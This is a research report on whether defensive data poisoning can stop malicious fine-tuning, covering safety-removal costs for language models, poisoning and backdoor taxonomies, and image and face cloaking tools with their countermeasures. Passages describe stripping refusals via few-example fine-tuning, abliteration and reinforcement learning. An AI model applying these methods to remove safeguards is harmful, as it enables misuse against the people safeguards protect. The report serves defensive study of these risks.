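# Defensive data poisoning as a tool against malicious fine-tuning

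## Malicious fine-tuning and the idea of poisoning its data

Defensive data poisoning means deliberately altering data to stop others from training an AI model on it for a purpose that the poisoner considers harmful or unauthorised. An illustrator might add faint noise to pictures before posting them, so that an image generator trained on them picks up the wrong style. The idea is attractive for open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and change. Once such a model is public, its developer can no longer control what other people train it to do, but those people still need data, which someone could perhaps poison.

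### How fine-tuning works

A neural network is a very large formula whose output depends on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training means giving the network an example, measuring its error, called the loss, adjusting every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeating. The first and most expensive round, pretraining, typically uses a large part of the public web. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset to give it a new skill, style or behaviour. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of a user who fine-tunes an image generator on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock.

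Much fine-tuning now uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains only small additional matrices. For example, a layer's weight matrix W might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, and the layer then computes with W + BA. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one percent as many as W. This saves enough memory for many jobs to run on a single graphics card, and it produces a small file that people can share and attach to their own copy of the model.

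Image personalisation is the best-known use. The trainer collects a few pictures of one person, object or style, captions them with a distinctive word, and fine-tunes the model until including that word in a prompt reliably reproduces the subject.

### Three malicious cases and what they cost

Fine-tuning is malicious when its purpose is to give a model a harmful ability or to remove its safeguards. It works the same way as the fine-tuning in the cow example. This report treats three cases separately because their requirements differ.

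One form of malicious fine-tuning is training a model to imitate an artist or make sexual images of a real person. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, by the end of 2024. These models had almost 15 million downloads, and four in five carried a LoRA tag. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram, and of some 2,000 such models examined more closely across two sites, 96 percent targeted women. Some uploaders reported using about 200 images and many as few as 20, while one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on hardware with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. These figures are self-reported, but the number of finished models makes them easy to believe. The same procedure works for an artist's style, with that artist's pictures in place of the portraits.

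Removing a language model's refusals takes even less. Developers train chat models to refuse requests such as for help with a bomb. Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) that ten examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model. He also reports that LoRA on one graphics card, for under $200, cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about one percent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites another case that took roughly a hundred examples, few enough for anyone to write in an afternoon.

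Some methods need no example answers. "Abliteration", which Hadley describes, removes a model's capacity to refuse by editing its weights directly, without training data. It can degrade the model, though a targeted version has worked on Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the desired ones. They rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts, which brought the refusal rate of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, close to zero without loss of general ability. Their procedure needed prompts and a reward, but no collection of harmful answers that a third party might have falsified.

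Adding dangerous technical knowledge is harder, and its cost is much less certain. Wallace and colleagues treat it as a separate type of malicious fine-tuning and assume a skilled adversary with a seven-figure dollar computing budget. To maximize gpt-oss's biology capabilities, they trained it on public question sets, internal datasets and laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. They note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of this data. The resulting model still trailed OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of their own biology tests.

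The amount of text an attacker needs depends on what the model already knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas other safeguards usually fail within several hundred steps. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a much lower figure, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Its filtered model of about one billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. When the model was also trained against medical text during pretraining, it needed 2.1 million.

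The figures of 0.1 million and 300 million don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues used exam-style questions about biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose. A model may learn the phrasing of medical articles before it learns the facts, and if so, the lower figure understates how much training it takes to gain usable knowledge. Neither figure implies a large expense. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that nobody knows how much the difficulty of obtaining training data holds attackers back. This is a central uncertainty for defensive poisoning, because the proposal is to make good data harder to get.

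### Open weights and fine-tuning services

Some companies keep their weights private and sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the result. Abuse is still possible, since the ten-example removal above went through a paid service, but the company can inspect the dataset, refuse the job, or shut off the finished model. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and restored the earlier version, as Casper and colleagues recount. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version has more than three million downloads a month.

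A person with the weights also has more freedom in training than a customer of a fine-tuning service, who can change little beyond the data. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which gives a formal account of the problem, assumes that an attacker with the weights can change the model's architecture, the loss and how the model generates its output.

### Poisoning, and who the poisoner is

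Data poisoning means placing altered or false examples in training data so that the trained model fails or misbehaves. Security researchers have studied it since 2006, almost always as an attack on whoever trains the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts these attacks by the attacker's aim.

- General failure, which NIST calls an availability attack, degrades the model on everything. In an early example, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail.
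- A targeted attack causes errors on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone.
- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers stuck a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the researchers had picked.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) reserves the term "data poisoning" for cases where the poisoner changes only the data and the victim does the training. It calls the attack "model poisoning" when the poisoner also interferes with the training procedure.

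In the defensive version, the poisoner is the protector, who wants to prevent a use of the data, and the trainer acts against the protector's wishes. *TextCloak* (2026), a method for shielding text from unauthorised fine-tuning, lets the data's owner use the same sensitivity to poisoned examples that attackers exploit.

With the roles swapped, a malicious fine-tuner can also use every defense against poisoning that NIST lists for honest trainers, such as removing suspicious examples before training or using training methods that tolerate bad data. Purification, which processes data to remove protective alterations, is another such defense.

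Poisoning meant to make a model fail outright is also harder to hide than a backdoor. A criminal who plants a backdoor wants the model to perform normally on clean data so that the victim suspects nothing. NIST observes that general failure, by contrast, usually shows up in ordinary performance checks. A fine-tuner who sees a bad result can look for other data and start again. A backdoor would escape those checks, but it is of little use to a protector who wants the model to fail outright, because the model keeps working until the trigger appears.

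### A perturbed example

For images the usual technique is a perturbation, a small computed change. To a computer a picture x is a list of numbers: a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them, each commonly between 0 and 255. The protector computes a second list of the same length, δ (delta), and publishes the sum

x + δ, where every entry of δ lies between −ε and +ε.

Here δ is the perturbation and ε (epsilon) is the limit on its size. If ε is 8, no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a casual viewer will probably not notice. A larger ε gives the protector more room to mislead the model but distorts the picture more.

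The protector picks δ, within the limit, so that a model trained on x + δ does badly at the unwanted task. Computing δ requires a model, and the protector rarely knows which one the trainer will use, so the protector uses a stand-in, called a surrogate model, and hopes that the effect carries over. The protector also usually controls the picture but not the caption that somebody later attaches to it, which security researchers call clean-label poisoning.

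Text does not fit this scheme well, because two words don't differ by a number, such as 8, in the way that two shades of grey do. NIST also notes that poisoned text should ideally keep its meaning to go unnoticed. Text poisoners therefore insert or replace characters, words or whole sentences.

### Where a protector can act

The most direct option is for protectors to alter the data they release, such as a portfolio, family photographs or a publisher's archive. This suits the image cases, where the pictures the fine-tuner wants often come from the victim or the artist. It does almost nothing to prevent the removal of refusals, because fine-tuners can do that with ten examples they write themselves, which protectors have no chance to alter.

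A more ambitious protector could publish misleading material across the web, such as plausible but wrong technical instructions, hoping that fine-tuners will collect it. According to NIST, an adversary with modest funds could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. However, the misleading material would also reach students, doctors and honest developers.

The developer of an open-weight model can instead modify the weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning fails or requires a lot of resources, which researchers call model immunization. This protects the model, unlike cloaking pictures, which protects the data. In a related proposal, which Casper and colleagues discuss, developers would plant false beliefs about hazardous procedures in their own models, but so far the methods generalise unreliably and are hard to scale up. Finally, a company that runs a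 fine-tuning service has little need for poisoning because it sees each dataset before training starts and can reject or change it.

### Four conditions for success

For defensive poisoning to stop a malicious fine-tune, four things have to hold.

The first is reach, which means the trainer must use the poisoned data. However good the poison is, it won't affect someone who has clean copies from before the poisoning or can write new examples. Immunization meets this requirement more easily because the protection is in the model's weights, although a fine-tuner can still choose another model.

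The poison must also make the trained model fail at the harmful task. A slightly worse portrait or an occasional wrong answer may not be enough. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines two levels of resistance that are useful for grading this effect. Under strong resistance, a model never passes a set threshold of harmfulness, however long the attacker trains it. Under weak resistance, it passes the threshold only after a minimum number of training steps, ideally more than the attacker's budget allows. Casper and colleagues think safeguards on open-weight models can achieve only weak resistance, because enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any of them. Weak resistance is probably the right standard for poisoned data too.

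The failure must also survive purification and dilution with clean data, which lowers the poison fraction (the poisoned share of the training set). It must occur in later models too, because a picture posted today stays online, and someone may use it to fine-tune an image generator that did not exist when the protector computed δ.

The last condition is selectivity, which means the defense must not harm legitimate users. Under the 2024 framework, an immunized model must maintain its performance on harmless tasks and, optionally, still allow harmless fine-tuning. Poisoned data needs a similar condition that also protects people who read it. This is especially difficult for dangerous knowledge because, as Wallace and colleagues observe, training for general science or cybersecurity can also produce harmful capabilities. The protector would have to spoil a text for malicious users while keeping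 it reliable for legitimate ones.

Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from work on privacy and copyright. There, the protectors are mainly people who post photographs, artists, and dataset owners, and the trainers are face-recognition companies or people imitating an artist's style. Hardly anyone has run an experiment that releases poisoned data to keep a model from learning something dangerous. This difference affects how much failure a protector can tolerate. An artist benefits if nine in ten imitators give up, but one person who successfully trains a model on instructions for a biological weapon may be enough to cause the harm the protector wanted to prevent.

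## Theory of who moves last, tested on cloaked faces

The most general argument against defensive poisoning comes from face recognition. The protector must choose a perturbation before publishing a picture, while the trainer can take years afterwards to choose a training method. The argument responded to Fawkes and LowKey, two free tools that people use to cloak their photographs before posting them.

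### How a cloak misleads a face recogniser

Most face recognisers use a neural network, the feature extractor, to turn each face into a list of numbers (a feature vector). Photos of the same person produce vectors that lie close together. The operator collects photos of named people, many from social media, and stores their vectors. When a new photo arrives, perhaps from a security camera, the system computes its vector and returns the name attached to the nearest stored one. Some systems instead train a small classifier on the extractor's vectors.

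In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) aimed to corrupt the stored vectors. Their software works as follows, where Φ(x) is the feature vector of a photo x.

1. It looks through a public collection of other people's faces and picks a target person whose features lie far from those in all of the user's photos.
2. It pairs each of the user's photos x with a photo t of the target, and searches for the perturbation δ that brings Φ(x + δ) as close as possible to Φ(t). A limit on how different the photo may look to a human viewer constrains the search.
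3. The user posts the cloaked photos and tries to keep ordinary ones offline, for example by removing name tags from friends' pictures.

Suppose Alice does this. A recogniser trained on her cloaked photos associates her name with features near the target's. When a security camera takes an ordinary picture of her, her features are far from the target's, so the recogniser returns whoever is nearest, say Bea. The trainer's database must therefore include somebody like Bea, though it need not include the target. In one test, protection was 68 percent when the database held only two people and over 99 percent when it held more than six.

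Alice doesn't know the trainer's extractor, so Φ is a surrogate model. Cloaks that moved a face far in one extractor's feature space moved it much less in another's. To address this, Shan and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the surrogate is trained on perturbed images until small changes hardly affect its output. A perturbation that still shifts the robust surrogate's features usually shifts those of other extractors too.

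*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) pushes a face's features away from the original in any direction that works, with no target person. It searches for an altered picture that maximises the average feature distance from the original across four surrogates, minus a penalty for visible change. It includes the distance for a blurred copy of the altered picture, so that a trainer can't undo the cloak simply by blurring it. The calculation also covers face detection and cropping, which commercial systems do before they extract features.

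### Success rates and early failures

Shan and colleagues measured protection as the share of a user's ordinary photos that the recogniser gets wrong. They report at least 95 percent protection with surrogates made robust by adversarial training, and 100 percent against the commercial services of Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. The commercial test used only 50 cloaked and 32 ordinary photos of one co-author. Cloaks from a surrogate without adversarial training gave 100 percent protection at Microsoft, but 34 percent at Amazon and none at Face++.

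Cherepanova and colleagues ran a larger test with FaceScrub, a collection of photos of 530 celebrities, and cloaked the stored photos of 100 of them. Amazon's service, which also had to search a million other faces, ranked the right person first for 0.6 percent of these people's ordinary photos, down from 93.7 percent without protection. The right person appeared among its 50 closest matches only 2.4 percent of the time. Microsoft's service recognised 0.1 percent of the photos. Fawkes, on its strongest setting, did badly in the same tests, with Amazon still recognising 77.5 percent and Microsoft 74.2 percent.

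LowKey was weaker on full-size photographs, where Amazon's list of 50 matches included the right person in about a third of cases. Cherepanova and colleagues warn that robust systems built specially for the purpose may get around the tool.

In January 2021, about half a year after Fawkes was released, Janssen and Carton trained Microsoft's service on 70 cloaked photos of one of themselves (*An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*, 2021). The service recognised all 31 ordinary test photos at every cloaking strength, although its average confidence fell from 96.6 to 79.3 percent at the highest. The researchers' photos and software version differed from those in the original test, so the result doesn't prove that Microsoft had changed its service. But the Fawkes developers reported signs in early 2021 that the service had undergone adversarial training against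 their cloaks, and they issued a fix, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026).

Protection also weakens when uncloaked photos leak. In tests by Shan and colleagues, it fell below 39 percent once more than 15 percent of the user's training photos were uncloaked. They propose a second online account under another name, with pictures altered to have the user's real features. This kept protection above 87 percent while uncloaked photos made up less than 31 percent of those the trainer held. It worked less well when the user had to guess which of several extractors the trainer had.

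### One round or many

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that such tests leave out time. They describe the contest as a game, a standard way in security research to state who acts when and what each side knows.

In the static game, the protector starts with photos X labelled with names Y, perturbs X and publishes the result. The trainer trains a recogniser f on the perturbed photos with their correct names. Then f receives an ordinary photo x of the protector, whose name is y. The protector wins if f(x) ≠ y and the published photos still look like the originals. Each side moves once, so a cloak that defeats current recognisers is enough to win.

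The dynamic game has many rounds. In each round, the protector publishes new photos with whatever cloak is available at the time, and the trainer adds them to a collection. The trainer can retrain at any time, by any method, on any part of the collection. The protector can improve the cloak on future photos but can't change the copies the trainer already has.

Suppose a training method invented in round ten resists the cloaks of the first five rounds. The trainer discards everything newer, trains on the old photos and recognises the protector from then on. A better cloak in round eleven makes no difference, because the trainer no longer needs new photos. The old photos remain useful because faces change slowly, so a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still identify that person at 30. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, since a cloak has to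 defeat every future recogniser for as long as the face stays recognisable.

The two sides also know different things. A cloaking tool for the general public has to be easy to get, so the trainer can get it and study it. The trainer's model is usually secret, and the protector may never find out whether the cloak worked.

### Three trainers, same photographs

To test the argument, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used FaceScrub and three tools on their strongest settings: the original Fawkes (version 0.3), its April 2021 update (version 1.0) and LowKey. In each run, one of the 530 people cloaked all the photos that the trainer would collect, and everyone else cloaked none. The researchers then tested whether the recogniser could identify that person in uncloaked photos that were not in its training data. They repeated this with 20 different people and averaged the error rates.

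An unprepared trainer used WebFace, a standard extractor, and took no precautions. An adaptive trainer used the public tools to cloak photos of 265 of the celebrities, then fine-tuned WebFace to produce similar features for cloaked and ordinary photos of the same person. This took 500 training steps and required no knowledge of how the tools worked internally. A waiting trainer knew nothing about the cloaks and switched to a newer extractor.

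*Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the work, puts the adaptive trainer's error at 5 to 8 percent. The other figures below come from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. The unprepared trainer misidentified 8 percent of the photos of people who had not cloaked any.

| Trainer and extractor | Cloak | Error on the protected person's ordinary photos |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared, WebFace | Any of the three | 55–77% |
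| Adaptive, fine-tuned WebFace | Any of the three | 5–8% |
| Unprepared, Celeb1M | Fawkes 1.0 | 100% |
| Unprepared, Celeb1M | Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | 6% |
| Waiting, fine-tuned CLIP | LowKey | 16% |

The two Celeb1M rows matter most for the claim about permanence. Fawkes 1.0 targets Celeb1M as its surrogate and worked perfectly against it. But it gave almost no protection to people who had already posted half their photos cloaked with the old version, because those photos were enough to identify them.

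The evidence on waiting is less clear than the argument. Fawkes 0.3 failed against every extractor except its own surrogate, including some that were older than the tool, so the passage of time can't explain the failure. Fawkes 1.0 failed against MagFace, which was published a month earlier. LowKey held up against MagFace and all the older face extractors. It failed only against a version of CLIP that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned on faces. OpenAI had released CLIP, a general image model, in the same month as LowKey. Even against this model, the cloak doubled the error rate from 8 to 16 percent. These results mostly show that cloaks can fail on designs their makers did not plan for, whether or not those designs are new.

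A side experiment on ordinary object recognition is better evidence of decay. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues perturbed pictures to mislead four models that were current in 2015, and those models' accuracy fell from 93 percent to zero (counting an answer as right if it was among the top five guesses). Another model from late 2015 scored 36 percent on the same pictures, and one from October 2020 scored 86 percent. The trend over the five years was clearly upward, although some 2019 models did worse than the best of 2018. One limitation is that the experiment tested finished models on perturbed pictures and did not train any on them.

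Detecting cloaked photos was easier than resisting their effects. A small classifier was trained on cloaked and ordinary photos of 25 people and tested on photos of 20 others. It found 99.8 percent of the cloaked photos, and 99.8 percent of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained only on Fawkes photos also worked on LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey photos missed more than half of the Fawkes ones. Someone training a model can use such a detector to discard cloaked photos and keep any ordinary ones. Police could also use it to identify people who are trying to hide.

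The tests used curated photos with one protected person at a time, which probably made the trainer's job easier than in practice. But the faces were already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks didn't have to withstand an unknown system's own processing.

### Does it cover every poisoning strategy?

In the game, the trainer wins if a training method that resists old cloaks ever appears. Saying that one will appear is a forecast, so the game alone does not establish the claim by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that no poisoning strategy can protect users from face recognition.

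The forecast seems sound for faces. A cloaked photo must still look like Alice to her friends, so it still contains everything needed to recognise her. A recogniser that came closer to human vision would probably be able to use that information despite the cloak, as people already do.

The same reasoning doesn't extend to poison that removes or replaces the information. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude tools that blur a face or swap it for another. Technical instructions with a falsified temperature are a similar case. The text doesn't contain the correct figure, so no future training method can recover it from that text, and the trainer would have to find it elsewhere.

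Secret randomness might stop the adaptive trainer. That trainer succeeds because the tool treats everyone's photos in much the same way, so a model that learns to ignore the cloaks on celebrities also ignores Alice's. If each user's cloak depended on their own secret, training on other people's cloaks might not teach the model to ignore hers. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that this is possible, but they call the design of such a cloak an open problem and add that it would still fail against a trainer who waits. Fawkes 1.0 introduced some randomness by varying which models it computes cloaks against, according to the change list in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023). The adaptive trainer still beat it, but random choice among a few models is a weak form of the idea, because a trainer can run the public tool many times and see most of what it produces.

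A protector may also be content with temporary protection. Although the dynamic game assigns no value to delay, someone hiding from a stalker this year benefits from a cloak that fails in three years. ICLR Blogposts defends technical protection on these grounds, as a stopgap until there is legislation, the remedy Radiya-Dixit and colleagues favour. But an adaptive trainer can defeat the cloak without waiting, so temporary protection works mainly against trainers who don't know about the cloak or don't care enough to deal with it.

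Shan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Fawkes was not future-proof, although they expected cloaks to keep pace with recognisers. Ben Zhao, one of the team, told the news service of the University of Chicago's computer science department that there might be short-term countermeasures but that such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. *SoK* (2021), a later survey by the same team, is more cautious. It finds that no existing tool gives strong protection against recognisers that keep changing, and cites work suggesting that a continuously adapting recogniser may always win against cloaks like theirs. It still rates the approach as promising if users could corrupt all their photos consistently, and advises developers to look for provable guarantees or to stop photos from being collected.

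Most people can't cloak their photos consistently, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photo among the cloaked ones greatly reduced protection. A trainer could also use only pictures from before the first cloaking tools, so even a perfect cloak wouldn't protect anyone with old photos online.

They also object that the tools create a false sense of security. Someone who would have kept their photos private may post them because they trust the cloak, and be worse off when it fails. The objection comes with no figures for how many users do this, which determines how much harm results. People who would have posted their photos anyway lose little from a failed cloak, though a detector might single them out. The objection could also apply to open-weight models if a developer released a riskier model believing that poisoned data would prevent misuse.

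### From face recognition to malicious fine-tuning

Much of the argument also applies to people who fine-tune image generators. Artists and families need public tools too, and a fine-tuner can run those tools on other pictures to learn how to remove or resist the perturbation. Copies of protected pictures are just as permanent, and a fine-tuner can wait for other people to build the better open-weight model they need. These points apply as much to Glaze and Nightshade, the Fawkes laboratory's later tools for use against image generators, as to Fawkes itself.

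In one respect, the fine-tuner is harder to defend against than a face-recognition company. Shan and colleagues assumed a trainer who wants to identify very many people and has no special interest in any of them. They concede that cloaking is less effective against a tracker targeting one person. Someone making sexual images of a former partner, or copying one illustrator, has chosen the victim in advance and so has a strong motive to look for uncloaked pictures or take new ones.

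Fine-tuners' lack of skill, however, favors protectors. People who follow a 15-minute tutorial to train an image model cannot build a robust extractor, and many may not know that cloaks exist. This advantage could disappear quickly, since one capable person can package a purification tool and share it. Protectors therefore have to worry more about the best freely available countermeasure than about the average fine-tuner's skill.

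Attackers' haste may give defenders a more durable advantage. A company can store photos for years at little cost until a model can resist the cloak, but a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate this week won't wait until next year for one. Some such people will give up if their first attempt produces a poor likeness. Under the 2024 immunization framework, this counts as weak resistance, with the delay measured in months instead of training steps.

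The largest difference is whether the trainer can tell that training went wrong. A face-recognition company can check its system on photos of people whose names it knows. Someone imitating a style can look at the pictures the model produces, and someone removing a chat model's refusals can ask it a forbidden question. A novice who fine-tunes a model on hazardous laboratory procedures has no easy test, because judging the answers takes the expertise that the novice hoped to get from the model. Trying the procedures would be slow, expensive and dangerous.

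Acting last helps a novice trainer least, because waiting for a better method only helps someone who knows that one is needed. The poison in this case would have to be false content. A novice could still happen to notice the error by comparing several sources or by asking another model that learned the subject from accurate text.

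## Laboratory tests of images cloaked against generative models

The tests closest to malicious fine-tuning are those on image generators. In these tests, a trainer fine-tunes a generator on about twenty pictures of one style or person, which the protector has altered beforehand. The trainer can see from the output whether training worked, so the protection has to keep working when the trainer notices a failure and tries again.

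### How a generator learns from pictures

Most of the tests use Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight latent diffusion models. Such a model contains an autoencoder and a denoiser. The autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses a picture x into a shorter list of numbers, the latent z = E(x), and a decoder, which turns a latent back into a picture. The encoder reduces a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

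The denoiser learns to find the noise in a latent. In each training step, the software draws random noise n and a noise level t, and mixes the noise into the latent:

z_t = √a_t · z + √(1 − a_t) · n

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so at high noise levels hardly anything of the picture remains. The denoiser N, with weights θ (theta), receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the picture's caption c, and guesses the noise. The loss is the squared error of the guess, averaged over many draws:

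L(x, θ) = average of ‖n − N_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of it at a time, guided by the prompt, and decodes the result.

Fine-tuning repeats the training steps on the collected pictures. DreamBooth, a widely used method, adjusts the model's weights. Textual inversion, a related method, keeps the weights fixed and searches for an invented "word", represented as a list of numbers, that makes the model reproduce the subject.

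### Shifting the encoded picture

One way to disrupt this learning is to corrupt the latent. PhotoGuard does this to stop people from editing someone else's photo with a generator. According to *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the tool searches for a perturbation δ that moves the photo's latent, E(x + δ), toward the latent of another image. The generator then works from a latent that no longer matches what people see in the photo.

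Glaze applies cloaking to artistic style. Before designing it, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) tried the face cloaks Fawkes and LowKey on artworks, and both did poorly even when the cloaks were highly visible. A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, but a generator's features also cover objects, positions and colours because it has to redraw the whole picture. A cloak that shifts all of these at once uses most of the small change it can make to the image on features unrelated to style.

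Glaze therefore singles out the style:

1. It picks a target style T, such as Van Gogh's, at a moderate distance from the artist's own.
2. An existing generator repaints the artist's picture x in that style. The repainted version, Ω(x, T), keeps the subject and the composition.
3. Glaze searches for the δ that minimises ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖², where Φ is the generator's feature extractor, while the visible change stays within a budget p.

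Because the two pictures have the same content, their features differ mostly in style. The budget p is measured in LPIPS, a score that estimates how different two pictures look to a person. If a painter of realistic portraits cloaks a whole portfolio toward Van Gogh's style, a model fine-tuned on it should associate the painter's name with thick brushstrokes or an incoherent blend of the two styles.

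### Raising the training loss

AdvDM looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, θ), so that the denoiser makes large errors on the picture. It does not use a target image. Mist combines this approach with a second term that changes the encoded picture.

The difficulty is that θ does not stay fixed. Fine-tuning exists to lower the very loss that the protector has raised. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) write the protector's full problem as

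max over δ of [ min over θ of L(x + δ, θ) ]

The protector wants a perturbation δ that keeps a picture hard to learn even after the trainer has adjusted the model's weights as well as possible. Solving this exactly would require a complete fine-tune for every candidate δ. Anti-DreamBooth, a tool against fake personalised images, approximates the solution by briefly training a surrogate model on clean pictures, perturbing the pictures to raise the surrogate's loss, training the surrogate a little on the partly perturbed pictures, and repeating. The perturbation therefore accounts for some of what the trainer's model will learn.

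### Breaking the link between caption and picture

Unlike Glaze, which comes from the same laboratory, Nightshade is designed to counter companies that scrape pictures to train general models, so it has to work even when poisoned images are a tiny share of the training data (Shan, Ding and colleagues, *Nightshade*, 2023).

In the crude version of the attack, someone posts pictures of cats with captions about dogs. A model trained on enough of them draws cats when asked for a dog, but a person or a simple filter can spot the mismatch. Nightshade hides the mismatch. It starts with a real photo of a dog, x, whose caption is clearly about dogs, and a typical picture of a cat, x_a, made by a generator. It then searches for a small change δ to the photo that minimises ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖², where F is again a generator's feature extractor. People still see a correctly captioned dog, but the model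 trains on the features of a cat paired with the word "dog".

The formula is almost the same as Glaze's, and most of the extra strength comes from the consistency of the poisoned images. Ordinary photos of dogs vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out, while the poisoned ones all push the weights toward the same stereotyped cat.

### What the makers found

The Glaze team tested its cloaks on 26 to 34 unpublished works from each of four living artists and 30 works from each of 195 historical ones. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a weaker generator on 80 percent of each artist's pictures, then asked working artists to judge imitations of 13 of these styles. The first of two surveys had 1,156 participants. For Stable Diffusion, the artists judged that the imitation had failed in about 5 percent of ratings without cloaks and 93 to 94 percent with them. More than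 92 percent of the artists said they would post the cloaked pictures in place of the originals.

Glaze also worked much better than Fawkes when some uncloaked images were available. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, artists still rated the protection successful 87 percent of the time. Shan and colleagues attribute this to the kind of output. A face recogniser returns a single name, so a weakened cloak often changes nothing, whereas a generator's output varies continuously, so even a slight pull toward the wrong style shows in the picture. They give the same reason for Glaze's resistance to the adaptive training that defeated face cloaks. Training the generator to ignore cloaks made the imitations less like Van Gogh but also uglier, and success ratings stayed above 88 percent. These ratings depend on artists counting an ugly imitation as a failure, which is reasonable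 for commissioned art, but a poor sexual image of a recognisable person can still do harm.

Zhao and colleagues compared AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard by running textual inversion on works by three artists and having a classifier name the style of 100 generated pictures per artist. The classifier recognised the right style 99.7 percent of the time when the works were unprotected, 12 percent with PhotoGuard, 9 percent with AdvDM and under 1 percent with Mist. These methods clearly work against a trainer who leaves the pictures unaltered and uses the model for which the protector computed the perturbations.

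Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on 121 concepts, 91 of them everyday objects and 30 art styles. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and updated three finished models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pictures each. An attack succeeded if the generated picture failed to show the requested concept. An automatic classifier judged this, and so did 185 people, who rated 20 pictures each. Fifty poisoned pictures per concept gave a success rate of 70 to 80 percent, and 200 gave more than 84 percent. Plain mislabelling needed 500 to 1,000 pictures for a similar effect.

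The damage spread to related concepts, so a user couldn't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". For Stable Diffusion XL, Shan and colleagues grouped other concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the model's representation of text:

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group (average) | Failure rate, 100 poisoned pictures | Failure rate, 300 poisoned pictures |
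|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The error rate in the last row is no higher than that of an unpoisoned model, which was under 8 percent. However, attacking many concepts at once did affect all the others. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each brought the model's general image quality close to that of random noise.

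Captions with the word "dog" make up about 0.1 percent of LAION-Aesthetic, a common training set. An update of 100,000 pictures with the same share would contain about 100 pictures captioned with that word, so adding 100 poisoned ones would make half of the new "dog" pictures poisoned. The attack on 250 concepts added 25,000 poisoned pictures to an update of 100,000 clean ones.

Nightshade matters less against a malicious fine-tuner than against a company that scrapes images. Someone with twenty pictures of one victim can write the captions and only needs the model to depict that person accurately. Shan and colleagues leave that case to Glaze and Mist.

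### Trainers who treat the pictures first

Both Chicago teams tested countermeasures, but other researchers soon found better ones. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They assumed a forger who has access only to protected images and cleans them with freely available image tools before fine-tuning. The most successful of these tools already existed when the protections were released.

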